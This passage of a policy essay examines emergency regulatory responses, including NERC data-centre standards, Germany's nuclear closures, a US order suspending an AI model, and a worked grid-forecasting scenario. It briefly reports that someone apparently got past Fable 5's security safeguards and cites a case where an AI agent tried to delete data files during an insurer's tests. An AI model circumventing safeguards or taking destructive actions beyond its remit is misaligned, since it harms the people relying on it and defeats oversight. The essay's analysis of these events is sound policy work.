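The fifth action comes closest to addressing the Virginia problem, but it excludes "customer-initiated load reductions", which are what happened in 2024. For those reductions, the alert asks grid companies only to work with customers "where possible" on staying connected.

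Companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but the report did not have to include a plan to reduce the risk. A company could report that it had done nothing, and NERC could not penalise it.

FERC decided this was not enough. On 16 July it ordered NERC to submit binding standards by 31 December, saying the matter needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC had already promised to meet that date, so the order mainly made the deadline mandatory.

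Six days later, Virginia's data centres dropped about 3,800 MW of load. It would be unfair to call this a failure of the May alert, because eleven weeks is a short time to survey hundreds of sites and change their settings. A binding rule issued on the same day would probably not have prevented the loss either. The delay since July 2024 is harder to excuse, because NERC's first review had already traced the 2024 loss to customers' own equipment and settings, as POWER Magazine points out. According to PJM, one of its committee chairs said of the July 2026 sites that "they are disconnecting too early".

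NERC then moved faster than it had planned. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) had foreseen 45 days for comments on the draft standards and adoption by its board in December. The draft came out in August with a 30-day comment period, and NERC (2026) lists three new standards:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connecting a data centre, studying its effects and supplying data for simulations |
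| CLO-002 | Sharing operating data and communicating with grid operators |
| CLO-003 | Coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances |

Reliability standards for AI data centres and crypto miners passed the industry's final ballot by mid-October, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV for its register of data centres. A higher threshold spares small operators the paperwork, but twenty exempt 40 MW sites with identical backup equipment could still disconnect at the same time, removing 800 MW of demand from the grid.

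NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas RE, which oversees the standards in Texas, expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

None of the three standards specifies how large a disturbance a data centre must withstand before it may disconnect, which engineers call "ride-through". NERC has left that for a second round of standards in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own requirements for keeping data centres connected (PJM, 2026).

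The industry's objection helps explain why NERC collected data first. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that the guidance should reflect what the equipment can and can't do and should not single out one industry. Bad voltage can damage a server's power supply, so a badly chosen ride-through limit could destroy equipment or shut down a hospital's records. Collecting data first is reasonable if NERC needs it to set the limit. But NERC needed no new research to require sites to agree with the grid operator on how and when they reconnect. It could have made that narrow change much sooner, after the slow manual reconnections of 2024.

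The response to a similar problem with wind and solar plants was slow. These plants used to disconnect too easily in small disturbances, and PJM and its members agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

### Germany's nuclear closures

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Four days later Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth was already out of service. In May the government's reactor safety commission found that German plants had better protection against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had, but it was less satisfied with some older plants' protection against aircraft crashes.

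By then parliament had voted, on 30 June, to keep all eight shut and to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Fukushima had revealed little about German reactors, which face no tsunamis. Merkel argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could be so wrong about its risks, Germany should trust its own estimates less. That is a serious argument, but it applies to all estimates, including those for the coal plants that would run more often.

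Economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's reactor closures by using hourly records to work out which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost power. Their 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 puts it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato used a simpler method, based on average deaths per unit of coal power, and calculated in 2019 that Germany could have avoided about 4,600 deaths between 2011 and 2017, or roughly 660 a year, by cutting coal instead of nuclear power.

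Critics have raised several objections. Nobody can identify the people who died, so the totals depend on how deadly researchers assume a small increase in pollution to be. The cost estimate also depends on the value they put on a life, and halving that value would halve most of the cost. The European Union caps total carbon emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant fewer elsewhere, although the cap doesn't cover soot. Germany had also passed a law in 2002 that would have closed its last reactors in the early 2020s, and parliament had extended their lives only months before Fukushima. If a later government would have reversed that extension anyway, the 2011 decision caused less harm than the estimates suggest.

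The closures also removed some risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with three famous accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.17% chance of an accident each year. If an accident costs €200 billion, closing the eight reactors saves about €330 million a year on average, a ninth of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. To match that estimate, the risk would have to be about nine times the historical rate, or an accident in a crowded country would have to cost €1.8 trillion. Neither is impossible, and supporters of the closures can add that nuclear waste and public fear have costs too.

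The closures probably did more harm than good in the years these studies cover. The number of deaths is much less certain than people who quote it tend to suggest.

The first step was supposed to be a temporary, three-month measure, but the government did not base its eventual decision on the review. A court later ruled that the state of Hesse had unlawfully ordered two of the reactors to shut without giving their owner, RWE, a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out as a whole.

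### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government used export controls, which are laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

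Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5 is a public version with safeguards meant to block such uses. The government believed someone had found a way around them. Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed a few minor flaws which other companies' models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this case, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

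The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future ones. They also note doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to an AI model.

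The order did little documented lasting damage, mainly because it ended after 18 days. It might have been much more harmful if hospitals or grid companies had built Fable 5 into their control rooms, since they would have had no warning. The order was about foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for hundreds of millions of people because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality that evening. A phone call to the company's engineers before the letter went out would probably have revealed this.

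Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. No such process existed in June, so officials used a law written for another purpose. Similarly, the German state of Hesse stretched a clause of nuclear law to cover reactors that had shown no new fault, and NERC sent alerts because it could not give orders.

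### What the better outcomes had in common

The speed of a response doesn't explain how well it worked. The FAA acted within a day on the 787 and within nine days on the 737 MAX, but only the 787 measure worked. Germany acted in four days and probably did harm. Congress took two years to act on grid standards, and the delay did little harm.

The measures that worked best did not depend on what officials were least sure of. A trading pause works no matter who is selling, and a steel box contains a battery fire no matter how it starts. The instructions to 737 MAX pilots, however, relied on a wrong guess about how crews would react. In the earlier example of the grid company's scheduling model, this favours having a second engineer confirm each schedule, because that check can also catch human error or a bad data feed.

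It also mattered whether the regulator had power over the organisations that had to change. The SEC could give orders to exchanges, and the FAA to airlines, but NERC spent much of its 28 months on steps that would have been unnecessary if data centres had already been on its register. Fixing this kind of gap before a failure may be the most useful lesson from these cases.

End dates seem to have helped less than their supporters hope. The trading pauses had one, and each extension gave the SEC a reason to review how they were working. Germany's closure was also meant to last only three months, but parliament made it permanent within weeks of the safety review. The Fable 5 order had no known end date but ended sooner than either, probably because a rich company with millions of customers was asking about it every day.

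### How much eight cases can prove

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample. The FAA issues several hundred safety directives in a typical year and rarely grounds a fleet. After nearly all of these directives, the aircraft keep flying, no second crash follows, and nobody writes about the decision. A fair test of waiting would include those decisions, and waiting would look much better than it does after the 737 MAX.

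A few cases can also easily show a pattern by chance. Suppose someone sorts eight cases into good and bad outcomes and considers ten possible explanations, such as speed, scope or legal authority. If each explanation applied to each case at random, the chance that at least one would perfectly separate the good outcomes from the bad would be about 8%. If the author allows a single exception, as most authors do, the chance rises to about 52%. The explanations above have exceptions, and they came from looking at the cases, so they are ideas to test.

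The cases aren't independent either, because two come from the flash crash, two from Boeing and two from the same grid regulator. Some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, anyone who thinks a nuclear accident in Germany was likely would move that case to the other column.

A researcher could do better with a complete set of cases from one field, such as every emergency directive the FAA has issued since 2000. They would record what officials knew when they issued each one, and only then look at what happened next. With several hundred cases, they could check whether measures that don't depend on the cause do better. Aviation keeps good enough records for this. No such list exists yet for learned models in infrastructure, so regulators have to borrow from other fields and adjust for the differences. One difference is that a supplier can change a model on every customer's system in an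 hour, while an airline can't change every aircraft overnight. That makes a bad fix more dangerous but a quick restriction much easier to reverse.

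## Writing a safeguard that can be corrected

Officials often write an emergency order within hours of a failure, before they know its cause, so they will get parts of it wrong. Careful wording makes the mistakes easier to notice and fix.

Suppose several neighbouring grid operators use the same machine-learning model to forecast demand. On the coldest day in years, their forecasts are all far too low, and they have to impose rolling blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. More cold nights are coming, so the regulator must quickly make seven choices about its order, starting with which systems it covers.

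### Which systems the order covers

A regulator can define an order's scope by technology, product or function. An order covering "all AI used in grid operation" would include systems that nobody has thought of yet, which is attractive while the cause is unknown, but it would be hard to enforce. If four operators each have 150 programs with some learned component, and five inspectors can each check two programs a week, checking them all would take 60 weeks. Suppliers would stop calling their products AI, and operators would ask whether ordinary statistics count. If many such questions arrive in the first few days, the scope is probably too wide.

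If an order names one product and version, compliance is easy to check. But the supplier could release a new version the next day, and another vendor might sell the same model under its own brand. The order would cover neither, and the regulator might discover this only when an operator using one of them has the same failure.

Defining the scope by function, such as "any forecast used to schedule generation", covers renamed copies but also restricts sound models from other suppliers. For the grid, it works best to combine function and origin, so that the safeguard covers any forecast used to schedule generation that comes from the suspect model or a version derived from it. Operators can comply only if they know which models are inside the products they buy.

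### What operators must stop doing

A rule requiring operators to switch the model off is the easiest to check, but they lose a tool that may be accurate on ordinary days. The regulator could instead allow the model only in conditions similar to those in its training data, for example above −8°C. This limit would help if extreme cold caused the error, but not if a faulty update did.

A third option is to keep the model and require an engineer to approve each forecast, but engineers under time pressure may approve everything. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests investigating when people consistently accept an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. An inspector could do the same if engineers approved 400 forecasts and changed none. Either the forecasts were excellent or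 nobody was checking them, and including a deliberately wrong forecast in a training session would help show which.

The regulator can also leave the model alone and order operators to hold more generation in reserve. This costs money every day it applies, but it protects customers whether the fault lies in the model, the weather data or a power station.

### Which fallback replaces the model

If the order bans a model without naming a replacement, each operator has to improvise one that night. Going back to the previous version is quick, but that version may have the same weakness. The similar-day forecast described earlier is less accurate but easier to understand.

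Operators can rely on a simple method only if they know how large its errors are. The Financial Stability Board describes a bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and kept using the old one. In another of the board's examples, a lender runs both kinds of model and compares their results. The lender would already know how its fallback performs, unlike a company that retired its old model years ago.

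The worst fallback is one that fails along with the model. If both use the same weather forecast and the forecast is wrong, switching achieves little. The order should therefore name the fallback's data sources as well as its method.

### What evidence people must keep

If a regulator orders that "all relevant records" be preserved, an engineer working at three in the morning may not know which ones are relevant. A short list is clearer but may leave out a file that matters. The regulator can therefore name the few records that investigators need for a replay and also forbid deleting any others for 30 days.

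The order has to bind the supplier too. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without affecting the records that US utilities keep under CIP-010, a NERC standard on changes to computer systems. The records a utility gives investigators could therefore show no sign that its model had changed.

A badly designed order can also reward concealment. Suppose an operator's forecast is badly wrong on a night when nobody loses power. If the operator reports the error, the regulator will make it switch off the model, which will cost it $2 million. If it says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being found out. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for silence is above $20 million. But if the regulator lets operators that report keep the model and hold extra reserve instead, at a cost of $200,000, any fine above $2 million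 is enough.

US aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the US power sector, NERC's sanction guidelines take account of whether a company reported its own violation or tried to hide it, as Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains.

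Leniency will let some careless operators escape punishment, but regulators can limit it to prompt reports of unintentional errors. If reports of near-misses stop soon after an order takes effect, regulators should suspect that the order is discouraging operators from reporting.

### Who may grant exceptions

Some exceptions can't wait for a regulator's approval. If the fallback crashes during a cold evening, the duty engineer may have to use the banned model for a few hours. Letting the engineer decide is fast, but it means the operator approves its own exception. A regulator's official is more independent but may be asleep or may not understand the problem. The order can let the engineer approve a short exception, perhaps 12 hours, and require a named official to approve anything longer.

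Narrow exceptions can make a strict order less burdensome. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it still allowed permits for flights without passengers so that airlines could move the planes to storage.

The regulator should count the exceptions and publish them. If operators have used them on 15 of the 20 coldest days, the order has hardly applied when it mattered. It can also be a bad sign if nobody requests an exception, because staff may be ignoring the order.

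### When the order lapses

A fixed end date makes clear when an order will end, but the order may expire before the evidence is available. An order that lasts "until the cause is known" may last forever. A review date alone is weak because officials can postpone the review. The best order usually ends when a stated condition is met or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, and can be renewed only a limited number of times.

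The order's duration should match the length of the investigation. If a laboratory needs six weeks to test the model, a 14-day order will need two renewals before there is any new evidence, and officials will get used to signing renewals.

Suppose an order is no longer needed, but there is a chance $q$ that officials renew it at each review anyway. The average number of unnecessary renewals is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

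If $q$ is 90%, a 30-day order is renewed nine times on average, so it lasts another 270 days. If officials must give new reasons each time and $q$ drops to 30%, the order lasts about 13 extra days on average. How hard the order is to renew therefore matters more than whether it has an expiry date.

Two American orders show what difference a limit on renewals can make. In September 2008 the SEC banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in about 800 financial shares. The law limited the ban to 30 days, and the SEC ended it after about three weeks. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, later said the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. The legal limit would have ended the ban soon even if nobody had been willing to admit a mistake.

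In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before it was due to close. The order could last up to 90 days, but the law doesn't limit renewals, and the department renewed it in August and November. The plant's owner put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September. The department said the region risked power shortages, while Michigan's attorney general denied that there was an emergency. A shortage can last longer than 90 days, so repeated renewals don't prove that officials are acting out of habit. A better test is whether they can cite new facts each time, such as a forecast for the coming season.

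### What extends or lifts the order

The order must state what happens if nobody makes a decision. It makes sense for the order to lapse if the restriction is burdensome and officials could quickly impose it again, and to continue if the restriction is little burden and a repeat of the failure could kill people.

The supplier must be able to meet the condition for lifting the order. If the condition were to prove the model "safe", suppliers would have little reason to try, because nobody can prove that. A better condition is an average error below 3% on the 20 coldest days on record, measured by an independent laboratory. The supplier might tune its model to those days, so the laboratory should keep ten of them secret.

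To extend the order, officials should have to publish what they have learned since the last decision, what expense and harm the order has caused, and what evidence they are still waiting for. If they can't name any such evidence, another month is unlikely to help, and they should let the order lapse or propose a permanent rule through the ordinary procedure, with public consultation. An official who didn't sign the original order should make this decision, since people are reluctant to undo their own work.

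### Emergency powers that already exist

Regulators need the legal power to issue an order, even a well-written one. They have several emergency powers, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other kinds of failure.

| Authority | What it can order in an emergency | Time limit | Gap if a learned model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Suspend or change trading rules for shares | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days with an extension | Futures, which have a separate regulator |
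| US Department of Energy, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Make power stations run or networks share electricity | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | No clear power over forecasting software |
| US Department of Energy, after the president declares a grid security emergency | Measures to protect or restore the grid | 15 days, renewable | Covers attacks and solar storms, but not an ordinary software fault |
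| US Federal Aviation Administration | Ground aircraft or restrict their use | None fixed | No authority outside aviation |
| EU financial supervisors, under DORA | Make firms suspend a technology provider's service, as a last resort | Until the provider has dealt with the risk | Only providers that authorities have designated as critical |
| UK financial regulators | Impose requirements on a firm, immediately if necessary | Set by the regulator | Usually applies firm by firm |

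In the grid example, the Department of Energy could probably order more power stations to run, which would help whatever the cause. It is much less clear whether the department could make operators stop using a forecast. State regulators have done little to fill the gap. Mondaq found that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry.

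DORA gives supervisors the power closest to an order against a shared model, because they can tell many firms to stop using one provider. But a small specialist supplier may not be on the list of critical providers, even if ten banks rely on it.

### EU duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes lasting duties on organisations that provide or use high-risk AI systems. Providers must manage risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logging and make it possible for a person to stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

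These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The duties may never apply to the shared forecasting model. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft European Commission guidelines that were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, a system used to run critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is meant to be a safety component and the organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate law. Software that checks grid data for anomalies to monitor stability would count as a safety component, but a demand forecast would not, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions.

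This makes some sense, because protective relays still work when a forecast is wrong. But a bad forecast can use up the reserves that would have prevented a blackout. The classification also depends heavily on what the provider intends. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits safety functions to those the provider intends to prevent or reduce harm, and excludes systems meant only to improve performance. A supplier could sell the same forecasting model to two operators for different purposes, and only one copy might count as high-risk.

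The guidelines aren't binding, so they won't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company therefore has a reason not to redesign an old model, even if a redesign would make it safer.

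The Act also lets national authorities order corrective action or withdraw a system from the market, normally after finding that it breaks the rules. That power is of little use against a model to which few rules apply.

### What US model-risk guidance leaves out

US bank regulators replaced most of their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, the guidance still applies to other AI models, so it covers a learned model that scores credit risk but not an AI agent that makes payments.

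The exclusion matters less than it seems, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies also expect banks to use their general risk controls for anything outside the guidance. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

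The guidance treats it as good practice to examine models together for shared data, assumptions or methods. After a shared failure, such as one caused by a data supplier's mistake, a bank that had done this would already know which of its models to check. In July 2026, the agencies were still planning a public request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

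### What to prepare before a failure

Governments usually plan for the emergencies they consider most likely. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose starting instead with the capabilities a government may need. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register for years, but the UK's preparations for one did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

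Their method begins with scenarios built from every combination of three yes-or-no features. For each scenario, raters judge whether a government capability applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. Planners can use the ratings to find capabilities that help in many scenarios or are decisive in a few.

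These aims can lead to different priorities. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions ranked near the top for broad usefulness but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the numbers mainly illustrate the method. Its scenarios also concern extreme threats such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI.

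A grid regulator could adapt the method by asking whether the cause is known, whether several operators share the system, and whether they have tested a fallback. The yes-or-no answers give eight possible scenarios. If the authority to order extra reserve helps in seven of them and the authority to switch off a model helps in three, the regulator should probably secure the first before the second.

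China has gone further in writing down who does what. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September by a national standards committee sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Agreeing on the levels beforehand can prevent arguments about who is in charge. Zhang and colleagues describe four phases of the response: preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery. But the guidelines cover generative AI services, so an ordinary forecasting model would fall outside them. Zhang and colleagues also consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped.

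For finance, the Financial Stability Board's June draft set out 12 sound practices. The most useful in an emergency are a kill switch that can return work to people in stages, a plan for leaving a supplier, and a requirement that suppliers announce changes. The board published the final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study that supports this warning, in which an agent tried to delete data files during an insurer's tests. The practices are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether firms and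 supervisors use them.

The power industry is working on something similar. EPRI, a non-profit energy research organisation, launched SAFERai.power in August 2026 with more than 25 founding members, including NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. EPRI (2026) lists a risk framework, evidence templates and an assessment tool. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a planned register that would record each AI system's owner, supplier, permissions and dependencies. A regulator could use such a register to find every user of a faulty model in minutes.

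EPRI also plans to keep evidence about a product separate from evidence about how a utility uses it, because a sound product can be dangerous with the wrong permissions. Microsoft and NVIDIA are members too, and both have an interest in rules that make AI easier to sell. EPRI doesn't expect to release the full toolkit until 2028, so utilities need their own register in the meantime.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to understand the technology, consider whether they need it, set up proper governance, build in human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The principles are sensible advice for choosing a system, but they don't give anyone the authority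 to switch one off.

### The shared forecast, from the first hour to day 90

In this invented case, the grid failure happens on 15 January. Four operators together forecast a peak demand of 60 GW, but demand reaches 66 GW. Their 3 GW reserve covers half the shortfall, so they cut off 3 GW of customers in rotation for four hours. If each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs the economy $10,000, the loss is $120 million. The regulator can issue binding orders within the hour, which many real regulators can't.

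| Clause | Terms of the first order |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any forecast that an operator in the region uses to schedule generation and that comes from the shared model or a version derived from it |
| Restriction | On days forecast to be colder than −5°C, no operator may schedule generation from the model alone |
| Fallback | Operators also make a forecast from a similar past day, schedule for the higher of the two and together hold 4 GW of extra reserve |
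| Evidence | Operators and the supplier save the model, inputs, outputs and update history, and send copies to an independent laboratory within 48 hours |
| Exceptions | The duty engineer may grant 12 hours, and a named official decides on anything longer |
| End date | Day 30, with at most one renewal, to day 90 |
| Early lifting | Within a day, if the model's error is below 3% when the laboratory gives it the temperatures actually measured |

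If holding a megawatt in reserve costs $10 an hour, the extra 4 GW costs $960,000 on each cold day. That is worth paying if the reserve would prevent a $120 million loss and the chance of a repeat that day is above 0.8%.

The evidence arrives gradually, and the regulator adjusts the order as it does.

| When | New evidence | Change to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A fifth operator finds the model inside another vendor's product | None, because the wording already covers it |
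| Day 3 | The weather service had predicted −11°C, but the temperature fell to −17°C | Operators must use a second weather service, and the restriction applies if either one predicts less than −5°C |
| Day 7 | One operator has used exceptions on four of five cold days because it can't find enough reserve | It may pay a neighbour to hold the reserve |
| Day 14 | The laboratory reports its replay | Depends on the result |

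The discovery on day 3 shows a mistake in the original order. The regulator had used the weather forecast to decide when the restriction applied, so a forecast of −4°C on a night that reached −10°C would have left customers unprotected. The fallback used the same forecast.

**If the replay clears the model,** its forecast from the correct temperature is 65.5 GW, an error of less than 1%, which the operators' normal reserve would have covered. The regulator lifts the restriction and the extra reserve on day 15. Because the supplier may already be losing customers, the regulator also says publicly that the model was not at fault. The requirement for a second weather service stays until day 30, while investigators find out why the first service was wrong by six degrees. If the first service also uses a learned model, they have to start the same process again for that model.

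**Suppose the replay implicates the model.** Even with the correct temperature, the model forecasts only 60.8 GW, which would still have left the operators more than 2 GW short after using their reserve. On day 30 the regulator renews the order, but still only for cold days, because the replay found no problem in milder weather. The supplier retrains the model on data from colder regions. By day 60 the laboratory has tested the new version, including on the ten cold days it kept secret. The restriction ends if the new version passes and stays until day 90 if it fails.

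Other suppliers' models may have the same weakness, so the regulator also starts work on a permanent rule. It would require operators of any forecasting model to use a second method whenever the weather is outside the range of that model's training data.

**If the cause is still in doubt**

The supplier had overwritten the version that ran on 15 January, and two operators had not saved their data on snow cover. Depending on how the laboratory fills the gaps, the model forecasts between 61 and 65 GW, so its error could be above or below 3%.

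On day 30, the regulator expects eight more cold days before spring. Holding the extra reserve on those days would cost about $7.7 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of another shortage is above about 6%. The regulator therefore renews the order once, but lets operators stop running the suspect model if they have tested the fallback.

By day 60 the laboratory has nothing new to report. Letting the order lapse on day 90, 15 April, does no immediate harm because there are no cold days left for it to cover, but the danger returns in November. The regulator should therefore use the order's last month to propose an ordinary rule, starting on 1 November, that requires a second forecasting method in extreme weather and proper records of every input. Officials can justify both requirements without deciding whether the model was to blame. If the rule is not in force by 1 November, they may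 have to declare an emergency over a danger they have known about since January.
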